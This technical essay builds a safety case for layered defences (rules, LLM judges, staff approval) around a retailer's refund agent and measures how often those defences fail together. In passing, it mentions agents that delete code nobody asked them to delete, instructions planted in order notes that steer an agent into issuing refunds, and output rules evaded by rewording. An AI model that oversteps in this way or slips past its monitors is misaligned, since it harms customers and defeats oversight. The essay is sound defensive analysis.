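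The same two layers can be redundant against one harm but not against another. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which it runs commands without asking its user each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans whatever the agent reads for planted instructions, and a judge (Anthropic calls it a classifier) that checks what the agent is about to do. A planted instruction has to get past both. But sometimes the agent is overeager and, for example, deletes branches of code that nobody asked it to delete. The probe doesn't help here because there is no planted instruction to find. The only remaining defences are the model's own training and the judge, which missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

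### Layered and barrier arguments

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments used in safety cases into types. Two of the types are easy to confuse.

In a "layered" argument, each layer meets its own acceptance criteria, and together the layers make the system safe. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system that evaluates documents. Its policy layer requires approval before deployment, its testing layer requires scores above 95% for fairness and robustness, its control layer lets only approved users change the model's parameters, and its monitoring layer logs incidents within 24 hours. The system in the example is acceptable because it meets the criteria for all four layers.

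This argument depends on every layer working. If the control layer fails and an outsider changes the parameters, the old test scores no longer apply to the system, and a log entry the next day comes too late to prevent the harm.

In a "barrier" argument, several independent safeguards protect against the same harm. For example, if automated content filters fail, human review provides a second barrier. The claim that the defences hold when one layer fails needs an argument of this form, but the example is incomplete, because having a reviewer shows very little until somebody finds out how much the reviewer would catch.

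When one layer fails, another may stop hardly any of what it missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The judge blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143. Of the 116 commands that the judge missed, the testers blocked 6 and the other 110 got past both. The judge blocked 800 that the testers missed.

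Suppose a company used both the judge and human approvers, one after the other. Together they would miss 110 commands, or about 10%. The judge alone would miss 116, or 11%, and the approvers alone would miss 910, or 86%. The company would therefore be relying almost entirely on the judge. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making the judge the default. Even so, the gap is so large that a company should test its own approvers before it counts them as a barrier.

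### What a GSN link leaves open

Layered and barrier arguments look the same in GSN. In both, ordinary "supported by" links connect a goal to several goals beneath it. SCSC treats these links as an "indivisible combination", so the diagram does not show what happens when one of the lower goals is false. Two strategies under the same goal are not alternatives either, because SCSC treats both as required.

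Feakins and colleagues divide the argument in a sample GSN case by hazardous event, and then by controls applied during development, during deployment and after deployment. A reader cannot tell from the links whether the deployment controls would be enough if the development controls failed.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that GSN leaves experts to judge how supporting claims combine. They give each claim scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and calculate how the scores combine. In their example, two alternative measures against a hazard have belief scores of 0.76 and 0.57. Either measure would be enough, so the goal they support scores 0.85. If both were necessary, the same rules would give about 0.47, although the GSN diagram would be identical.

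In GSN, a solid diamond labelled "m of n" marks a choice that the author has yet to make, such as which one of three lower goals to include. It is used in argument patterns, which are templates for reuse, and the author normally has to replace it before delivering the finished argument. The symbol does not mean that one of three defences is enough while the system is running, although its label could suggest this.

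The retailer can express redundancy as a goal: "If the judge fails completely, the remaining layers keep unowed refunds at or below 1 in 100." This is a full sentence that could be false, and evidence can go beneath it. A strategy such as "Argument by redundant layers" would be worse, because SCSC warns that claims hidden in strategies go unsupported. The retailer needs one such goal for each layer that might fail. All of these goals have to be true, which is what GSN's ordinary links mean.

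SCSC also discusses a diagram in which "System has no common mode failures" appears as context for a failure-rate claim. SCSC would mark the statement as an assumption, which corrects the notation. But an assumption by definition has no support, and the single-failure claim depends heavily on this statement, so the retailer should make it a goal.

### The argument in five premises

The retailer can argue for the single-failure claim from five premises:

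1. The hazard list is adequate.
2. Every path to a listed harm crosses at least two layers able to stop it.
3. With any one layer assumed failed, the rest keep the risk acceptable.
4. No one cause disables two layers.
5. Somebody notices a failed layer and restores it in time.

Suppose something breaks. It disables at most one layer (premise 4), the other layers hold (premise 3), and the broken layer is working again before anything else breaks (premise 5). Premise 1 ensures that the argument covers the harms that matter. Premise 2 nearly follows from premise 3, because a path with only one layer is undefended once that layer fails. Stating it separately is still useful, because the retailer can check it against a plan of the system before measuring anything.

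Premise 1 is false if the list of harms leaves out a serious one, as the STPA work found with the people who receive presents.

A single path with only one effective layer refutes premise 2. To be effective, a layer must check an action before it takes effect, have enough information to identify it as harmful, and be able to block it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries that the retailer can use to find the paths: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment. A problem that starts at one boundary can spread to others, so the retailer has to follow each path to its end. For example, a customer might write an instruction to the agent in an order's delivery notes. Weeks later, the agent looks up the order, reads the notes and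 issues a refund.

Premise 3 fails if a test or calculation shows that the harm exceeds its accepted level with one layer switched off. The retailer has to assume that the failed layer stops nothing, which is much more pessimistic than assuming it makes mistakes at its usual rate.

Premise 4 is about common-cause failures, in which one event or shared weakness makes two or more layers fail together. Any plausible example refutes the premise if the agent keeps working. A flawed update to a model that serves as both agent and judge could do a lot of harm, for example, but a power cut that stops the gates does none if it also stops the agent. Layers may also partly overlap in the actions they miss, and only measurement can show how much.

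The retailer would have to give up premise 5 if it discovered that a layer had been broken for months. Redundancy makes such an unnoticed failure more likely, because if the rule layer stops working, the judge catches most of what the rules would have caught and nobody sees anything unusual.

### Which layers protect against what

The table applies premise 2 to release 1. "Yes" means a layer can stop the harm, though it will not always do so.

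| Path to harm | Model's training | Permissions | Rules | Judge | Staff approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unowed refund of £200 or less | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unowed refund above £200 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order details emailed to a stranger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent looks up another customer's order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buyer learns a present's new delivery address in the chat | Yes | No | No | No | No |
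| Stranger logs in using a discarded parcel label | No | No | No | No | No |

Staff approval protects against only one of the six paths.

The last two rows show that premise 2 is false. The gates inspect tool calls, and a chat reply isn't a tool call, so neither the rules nor the judge will check the message in which the agent gives the buyer the new address. That leaves the login as the only defence against the stranger with the parcel label.

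The retailer can repair the fifth row by masking redirected addresses in the order records, which adds a permission, and by making the agent send its chat replies through a tool, so that both gates can check them. Staff, who could still see the new address, would then handle replacements. A one-time code would strengthen the login, but the login would still be the only layer protecting the customer's purchase history, so a stranger who got past it could read what the customer had bought.

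Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of views on how much credit an assurance case should give to AI components. At one end is a pure "dependability perspective", in which AI components get no credit and conventionally engineered guards have to provide the assurance. An engineer who took this view would cross out the table's columns for the model and the judge, leaving only the rules to prevent a small refund that isn't owed. The retailer can reasonably give the AI layers some credit when £40 is at stake, but has good reason to rely on conventional layers where a disclosure could put somebody in danger.

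### Failing each layer in turn

Premise 3 needs numbers. Suppose customers make 50 requests a month for refunds they aren't owed, all for less than £200, and the retailer's limit is ten such refunds a month. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to stop. Suppose the miss rates are 50% for the model, 60% for the rules and 20% for the judge, and assume for now that the layers' misses are independent.

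| Failed layer | Calculation | Unowed refunds paid per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 3 |
| Model's training | 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 6 |
| Rules | 50 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 5 |
| Judge | 50 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 15 |
| Permissions or staff approval | No change | 3 |

The retailer is well within its limit when every layer works, and it stays within the limit if either the model's training or the rules fail. But if the judge fails, the retailer pays 15 refunds it doesn't owe, which is over the limit, so the single-failure claim is false.

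The retailer could fix this with better rules. When the judge is down, 25 of the 50 requests get past the model, so the rules would have to stop 15 of those 25, or 60%, up from 40% now. Sending staff any second claim that an account makes within 90 days might achieve that, though the retailer would have to test it.

If the judge failed for only one week in four, the month's total would be about six, well within the limit. But this assumes that somebody notices the failure within the week. Premise 3 would then depend on premise 5, and both would be false if the judge failed without anyone noticing.

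The model needs special treatment because it both proposes actions and refuses some of them. A failed model might do worse than accept all 50 requests. If it misread orders and proposed 300 refunds a month that customers were not owed, 36 would get past the rules and the judge. The retailer could add a rule that allows refunds only for claims customers have opened on the website, so that the agent cannot invent claims.

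The assumption that misses are unrelated is also optimistic. The model and the judge both read the customer's account of the cracked kettle but cannot see the kettle itself, so a good liar may fool both. In that case, the true figures are higher.

The limit for disclosures, one every 20 months or 0.05 a month, is far harder to meet. Suppose ten buyers a month ask where a redirected present went. Whichever layer fails, the remaining layers must together miss no more than 1 in 200 of these requests, so a judge that misses 20% can't meet the limit alone. If the masking failed but a rule searched outgoing text for the address and missed it 1 time in 100, the rule and the judge together would miss 1 request in 500. That is 0.02 disclosures a month, which is within the limit as long as the other paths add no more than 0.03.

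### Layers that exist only on paper

A "yes" in the table can be wrong if the layer does not work the way its name suggests.

Suppose a customer asks for a £260 refund on a coffee machine, and the approver sees only the agent's summary: "Arrived broken, photo confirms it, refund due." If the agent has misread the photo, the summary repeats the mistake, and the approver has nothing to check it against. The same error has then made both the model and the approver fail, which refutes premise 4.

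Anthropic designed its judge to avoid this problem. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so the agent can't, in Anthropic's words, "talk the classifier into making a bad call". When the engineers put the prose and the output back, the judge did worse on overeager actions. Without the tool output, though, the judge cannot tell whether a job number in a command came from a real lookup or the agent made it up. The retailer can likewise give its approvers the customer's messages, the photo and the refund history straight from its own systems. It can then test the approvers with wrong summaries, preferably late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

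Some actions may bypass a gate, and a gate's measured miss rate applies only to the actions that reach it. If 20% of harmful actions bypass the judge and it misses 10% of the rest, the real miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the judge, because the user can review the edits through version control. This relies on the user undoing harmful edits instead of another layer blocking them, which is sensible for files but would not work for a leaked address, because a leak can't be undone.

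Users can open much larger gaps by accident. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge. The retailer needs a list of every way its agent can affect the outside world and the gates each one passes through. Such a list would have exposed the problem with chat replies.

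Finally, a gate may refer a decision to someone who isn't available. Suppose the £260 request arrives at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. If the system approves it after an hour without an answer, the retailer has no approval layer at night, and a fraudster who notices could exploit that. If the system refuses or waits, the layer still works, but the customer has to wait. Claude Code hands over to its user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When it is running without an interface, it shuts down instead because there is nobody to ask.

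An absent member of staff can affect several layers at once. The rules send some emails to staff, the judge may send them doubtful refunds, and large refunds need their approval. If all of these go into one queue that approves requests automatically after an hour, that single setting weakens three layers. Every gate should therefore refuse requests that staff don't answer.

Even this is safe only if doing nothing causes no harm. A customer who mentions an electric shock from a heater needs an answer that night, so the retailer needs either staff on call or a safety message written in advance.

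### The full argument

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a comparable safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. The argument has one branch for harm through the code in the company's products and another for harm through all other pathways. The safety case supports a decision about whether to fund more work, by showing that a case could be made once the controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives. It does not conclude that the agent is ready to use.

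The retailer's argument is at a similar stage. The version below includes the repairs to release 1, and several of its goals are undeveloped. A critic could also dispute J1, because approvers who know that a judge has already checked a refund may look at it less carefully.

- G1 (goal): From 1 January to 30 June 2027, release 1 of the refund agent, used within its operating context, keeps each listed harm within its accepted level.
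  - *in context of* C1 (system): The listed versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, rules and judge; the login with a one-time code; the staff approval procedure; masked addresses; chat replies sent through a tool
  - *in context of* C2 (operating context), C3 (harms) and C4 (accepted levels): Unchanged from the finished top-level claim
  - *supported by* St1 (strategy): Argument over the five premises for tolerating the failure of any one layer
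    - *in context of* C5 (meaning of failure): A failed layer stops nothing, and a failed model may also propose harmful actions that nobody requested.
    - *in context of* J1 (justification): A working layer only blocks actions, so a limit that holds without the layer also holds with it.
    - *supported by* G2 (goal): The list of harms in C3 is adequate.
      - *supported by* Sn1 (solution): STPA records and review minutes
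    - *supported by* G3 (goal): Every path to a listed harm crosses at least two layers able to stop it.
      - *supported by* St2 (strategy): Argument over each identified path
        - *supported by* G3.1 (goal): An unowed refund of £200 or less must pass the model, the rules and the judge.
          - *supported by* Sn2 (solution): Map of the agent's actions and the gates they pass through
        - *supported by* G3.2 (goal, undeveloped): An unowed refund above £200 must also pass an approver who sees the original records.
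        - *supported by* G3.3 (goal): An email of order details to a stranger must pass the model, the rules and the judge.
          - *supported by* Sn2 (solution)
        - *supported by* G3.4 (goal): A lookup of another customer's order must pass the permissions, the rules and the judge.
          - *supported by* Sn2 (solution) and Sn3 (solution): Access test report for the order lookup
        - *supported by* G3.5 (goal, undeveloped): A present's new delivery address must pass the masking, the rules and the judge before it reaches the buyer.
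        - *supported by* G3.6 (goal, undeveloped): A stranger must pass at least two layers to see a customer's orders.
    - *supported by* G4 (goal): With any one layer failed, the remaining layers keep each harm within its accepted level.
      - *supported by* St3 (strategy): Argument over each layer, assumed failed in turn
        - *supported by* G4.1 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if the model's training fails.
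        - *supported by* G4.2 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if the permissions fail.
        - *supported by* G4.3 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if the rules fail.
        - *supported by* G4.4 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if the judge fails.
        - *supported by* G4.5 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if staff approval fails.
        - *supported by* G4.6 (goal, undeveloped): The accepted levels hold if the login fails.
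    - *supported by* G5 (goal, undeveloped): No single cause disables two layers while the agent keeps working.
    - *supported by* G6 (goal, undeveloped): The retailer notices a failed layer and restores it before another is likely to fail.

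## Whether the layers fail independently

The retailer estimated three unowed refunds a month by multiplying 50 requests by the miss rates of the model, the rules and the judge. That calculation is correct only if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. Premise 4, that no single cause disables two layers, covers the same problem for events such as a bad update. If the layers tend to fail together, the retailer's estimate is too low, perhaps by a lot.

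### The appeal of multiplication

An example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why layered defences are so attractive. One developer has a single safety technique that fails one time in 100. Another has ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, each technique is just as reliable, but the chance that they all fail together is one in ten. That is a billion times higher, and the second developer would have been better off with the first developer's single technique.

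Dung and Mai then asked how much the failures of real techniques overlap. They considered seven techniques for alignment (making a model behave as intended) and seven conditions in which a technique might fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or generalise from its training in a dangerous way.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how developers already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A variant uses an AI's ratings instead. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai mark AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation as vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions, and human feedback as vulnerable to five of those six. Because the weaknesses overlap so much, a developer who used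 all three techniques would have protection much closer to one layer than to three.

A better pair is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly defeats both, and it defeats six of the seven techniques. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai reached all these ratings by argument rather than experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. Their text also contradicts their table in a few places.

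The analysis covers training, not gates, but it suggests that the retailer was right to count the model's training as one layer, however many techniques the developer used. It also gives a reason to worry about the judge, because the judge is a language model too and its developer probably trained it in much the same way as the agent's model.

### Overlapping misses and common causes

If two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ fail independently, their joint miss rate is p₁ × p₂. The retailer's rules miss 60% of refunds that aren't owed and its judge misses 20%, so together they would miss 12%.

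If the layers don't fail independently, the joint miss rate could be as high as 20%. It can't be higher, because the judge misses every request that both layers miss. The joint miss rate of any set of layers is at most the smallest of their single miss rates. The retailer can use this limit to redo its earlier calculation without assuming independence, still allowing ten unowed refunds a month.

| Failed layer | Unowed refunds a month if layers are independent | Worst case |
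|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 |
| Model's training | 6 | 10 |
| Rules | 5 | 10 |
| Judge | 15 | 25 |

While the judge works, it keeps refunds at the limit by itself, however much the other layers' failures overlap with its own. (The rule about claims opened on the website addresses the separate problem of a failed model that invents refunds.) If the judge fails, the worst case is 25 refunds. To reduce this to ten without assuming independence, the retailer would need rules that miss no more than 20% on their own, or a test showing that the rules stop at least 15 of the 25 requests that get past the model.

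The part of the argument about disclosures does depend on the layers failing independently. The retailer considered what would happen if the masking of redirected addresses failed, leaving a rule that misses 1 request in 100 and a judge that misses 1 in 5. Multiplying these rates gave 1 in 500, or 0.02 disclosures a month, which is within the limit. In the worst case, the judge misses every request that the rule misses, and the rate is 1 in 100, or 0.1 disclosures a month, which is twice the limit.

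The usual measure of overlap is the correlation coefficient φ (phi). If P is the joint miss rate, then

φ = (P − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between two layers' misses is zero if the layers are independent, positive if they miss the same requests more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. It can reach 1 only if the layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 50% of requests and the other misses 20%, the correlation can be at most 0.5.

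Phi describes layers that are working but make mistakes, and does not cover common-cause failures. For example, the retailer might keep its permissions and its rules in one settings file, and somebody might overwrite both by uploading an old copy. Reliability engineers describe such failures with the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too.

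Suppose the permissions and the rules are each down for ten hours in the six months that the safety case covers. If the failures were independent, both would be down at once for about a minute and a half. With a beta factor of 0.1, a tenth of each layer's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, so both are down at once for an hour, about 40 times as long. The retailer would never discover this overlap by looking at each layer's reliability separately.

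### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Engineers once hoped to get independence by asking separate teams to write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Supporters of the method replied that better development practice would restore independence. Knight and Leveson answered that this was a conjecture that needed its own evidence.

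Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, had already built a mathematical model of such coincident errors. The main idea is that some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on case x. Two teams that never speak to each other will both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

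mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. If some cases are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even when the teams work in complete isolation.

Suppose 90% of the retailer's fraudulent requests are clumsy and 10% are convincing. Each of two judges misses 5% of the clumsy requests and 65% of the convincing ones, which is 11% overall. Multiplying the two judges' overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 1.2%. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.65², or about 4.5%, and almost all of those misses are convincing requests.

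Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, which may have difficulty with different cases. The covariance between the two kinds of difficulty then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose the retailer replaces one judge with a rule based only on an account's history of claims. The rule misses 12% of clumsy requests but just 2% of convincing ones, because practised liars tend to have claimed before. It also misses 11% overall, but the joint miss rate is now 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.65 × 0.02, or about 0.7%. This is lower than the 1.2% that independence would give, because the requests that are hard for the remaining judge are easier for the rule.

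Different layers do not protect against something they all fail to detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of Telugu written in a different script. If the filter on a model's input cannot parse it, the filter on the output probably cannot either.

A second version may still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Airbus flight control systems have used diverse software for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the systems that had it. But it is hard to know how much a second version adds in a particular system. Testing can answer this for moderate failure rates, but not for tiny ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that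 experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable systems, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. A developer who claimed a failure rate of one in ten billion would therefore rely on an assumption that nobody could check.

### A layer simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which it is safe to multiply probabilities. It came out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

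Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it will never fail in a critical way, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so assessors estimate the probability that the system is imperfect.

Suppose the complicated system, A, fails on a share p_A of demands, and the simple one, B, has a probability p_B of being imperfect. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. The probability that both fail on a random demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, that probability is at most 1 in 100,000.

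Hard cases don't invalidate this multiplication, even though B's failure rate might well be higher on the cases that are hard for A. p_B is the probability that the design has any critical fault, not a failure rate, and it doesn't change from one demand to the next.

The result holds only if each system can prevent the harm alone, very little machinery connects the two, and the engineers have identified the right critical property. If they have chosen the wrong property, proving that B satisfies it doesn't show that B prevents the harm. Suitable evidence that B is perfect would include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. One critical failure in testing would show that B is imperfect, and the limit would go back up to p_A.

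The assessors also have to estimate both numbers, and the errors in their estimates may be linked. For instance, if the retailer has misunderstood where its systems store addresses, both of its estimates are probably too optimistic. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

No language model can be B, and many rules can't either. The retailer's rule that searches outgoing text for the new address can't, because the agent could evade it by writing "number fourteen, Mill Lane" instead of "14 Mill Ln". A better candidate is a rule that, for any order the courier has redirected, lets the agent send only replies from a fixed list, none of which has a space for an address.

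Suppose the masking has failed, the judge misses 20% of disclosures, and the retailer thinks there is a 2% chance that the fixed-reply rule has a flaw. The limit is 0.2 × 0.02, or 1 request in 250. With ten requests a month, that is at most 0.04 disclosures a month, just under the 0.05 that the retailer allows.

The 0.04 figure is an average that reflects the retailer's uncertainty about whether the rule is perfect, which would mean no disclosures on this path, or has the worst possible flaw, which would mean about two a month. To rule out two disclosures a month, the board would need stronger evidence about the rule or a much better judge.

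### Measurements on real gates

Yang measured how often gates for agents miss the same actions. The test set had 1,119 possible agent actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, each labelled allow, warn or block. Yang counted misses among the 560 actions labelled block. The test covered a rule layer with 174 text patterns and four models acting as judges: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer gave a verdict on every action, so Yang could count joint misses directly.

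Of the two pairs in the table, multiplication works well for the rules and Opus but is off by a factor of almost five for the two judges.

| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that each layer missed, out of 560 | 75 and 59 | 59 and 59 |
| Single miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate predicted by multiplying | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Actions that both layers missed | 7 | 29 |
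| Actual joint miss rate | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| φ, calculated from these counts | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

The last row is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent, equally good layers that would produce the joint miss rate. If each of n independent layers misses a share g, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the actual joint miss rate P and taking logarithms gives

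n = ln P / ln g.

Real layers have different miss rates, so g is the geometric mean of those rates, or √(p₁p₂) for two layers. With this choice, two independent layers always score 2.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The actual joint rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, so ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 is 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint rate is 29/560, or 0.0518. The same ratio is then 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer.

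Complete overlap gives the minimum score, which is 1 if the miss rates are equal and higher if they differ, so Yang reports this minimum with every result. For these two pairs it is 1.06 and 1.00.

The pattern held for the other pairs. When an action counted as missed unless a layer blocked it outright, any two judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rules plus any one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65.

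#### Mixing vendors and improving single layers

A retailer that buys its judge from a different company still has only weak grounds for claiming independence. By the same strict count, pairs of Anthropic judges scored 1.22 to 1.32, and pairs with GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44. This small gain is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge, with full records, and its pairs with the other judges scored 1.26 to 1.34.

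A layer's accuracy when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. The retailer could make the same mistake by writing rules against badly forged receipts that its judge already recognises.

It is unclear why the judges tend to miss the same cases. Hard cases explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest might come from something the judges have in common, or from difficulty that the measure did not capture.

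#### Unfamiliar cases

The rule layer's miss rate of 13.4% is an average over three groups of actions with very different results. It missed about 6% in two of the groups, but one had been used to tune the rules and the other had led to patches. In the third group, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 actions, or 52.9%. On actions like these, the rule layer would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

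All three groups came from Yang's own project. On another team's set of risky shell commands, every layer missed most of the commands, and pairing the rules with a judge gave a result only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other. But the retailer has no reason to expect its own rules and judge to be equivalent to 2.06 layers, particularly since refund requests look nothing like shell commands.

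#### Counting escalations

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions to a person. If escalated actions count as stopped, it missed 8 (1.4%) and was by far the best judge, but if they don't, it missed 55 (9.8%) and was ordinary. Yang found that changing how escalations were counted reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most.

Neither count is right for a deployer that has not tested its staff. If staff wrongly approved half of what reached them, the miss rate would be (8 + 23.5)/560, or 5.6%. The retailer would therefore need to measure how well its staff handle the refunds the judge sends them.

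#### What the measurements leave open

The rules and the judges showed no detectable correlation, but Yang avoids calling them independent. With only seven joint misses, considerable correlation could go undetected. The 95% interval for the rules and Opus is 1.72 to 2.48 layers, which corresponds to a joint miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Yang also ran tests designed to establish independence. The main one used the odds ratio, which is how much a miss by one layer multiplies the odds of a miss by the other. The ratio is 1 for independent layers, and the test required the data to show that it was between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed, and three had so little data that they would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1. All four passed an easier test based on φ, but Yang rejected that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, despite an odds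 ratio of 8.5.

A more serious limitation for the retailer is that nobody in the study was trying to beat the layers. The actions were fixed in advance, but an attacker who learned each layer's weaknesses could aim for actions that every layer misses. Yang describes one earlier study with an adaptive attacker. It covered seven defences against single-message attempts to make a model break its rules, and φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of defences that the researchers could measure. Those defences all depended on the same model, so the figures may not apply to hand-written rules.

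The study also found a common cause of failure that a deployer could easily miss. Yang asked for one version of Opus, but the provider supplied another for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field in the record of each call. A retailer that chose different models for its agent and its judge should check that field, in case it is getting the same model for both.

### What this does to the refund agent

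The φ of 0.43 for Haiku and Opus is a reasonable figure to try for the retailer's model and judge, although Yang did not measure how a model's refusals overlap with a judge's verdicts.

The model misses 50% and the judge 20%. With φ = 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.43 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 18.6%. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes independence, gave 10%, and the worst case, complete overlap, is 20%. At this moderate correlation, adding the model's training to the judge lowers the miss rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

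If the rules still miss 60% independently of the other layers, the retailer pays 5.6 unowed refunds a month with every layer working, up from 3. If the rules fail, it pays 9.3, up from 5, which is barely within the limit of ten. The rules are therefore more valuable than their 60% miss rate suggests, and the retailer should hesitate before replacing them with a second judge that misses only 20%.

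### Which calculation needs which data

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* compares several ways to combine layers whose failures may be related. Its example is a care-home robot with one layer each for intent, surroundings and movement. In the paper's illustrative figures, these layers succeed on 95%, 90% and 92% of runs respectively, each pair fails together on 2% of runs, and all three fail together on 0.4%.

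| Calculation | Data needed | Probability that the robot is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three success rates and subtract 2 | Each layer's success rate | 0.770 |
| Multiply the success rates | The same, plus an assumption of independence | 0.787 |
| Add the joint failures of each pair to the first result | Success rates and how often each pair fails together | 0.830 |
| Count every combination of failures exactly | The same, plus how often all three fail together | 0.826 |
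| Multiply conditional success rates | Each layer's success rate on runs that passed the layers before it | 0.857 |

The first calculation is a guaranteed minimum and needs the least data. The paper presents the third as a minimum too, but its result is higher than the exact answer of 0.826. It overcounts runs in which all three layers fail, so it is a maximum. The last two calculations are exact and should agree, but they differ because the example's inputs are inconsistent. With these failure rates, the second layer would succeed on 91.6% of the runs that pass the first, not the 94% the paper uses.

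The retailer can't copy these formulas, because they count the robot as safe only if all three layers hold. Each of the robot's layers deals with a different danger, so if failures coincide, fewer runs go wrong in total, and assuming independence is cautious. The retailer's layers are redundant, and it suffers harm only if all of them miss. If their failures tend to coincide, assuming independence understates the risk. With the robot's figures, independence predicts that all three layers fail on 0.04% of runs, and the stated figure is ten times that.

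If the retailer knows only each layer's own miss rate, it has to use the smallest of them as the joint miss rate. To get a more accurate figure, it can run all the layers on the same test requests and count the joint misses. It can also multiply conditional miss rates: the share of requests that gets past the model, the share of those that gets past the rules, and the share of those that also gets past the judge. The product is exactly the joint miss rate, whether or not the layers fail independently.

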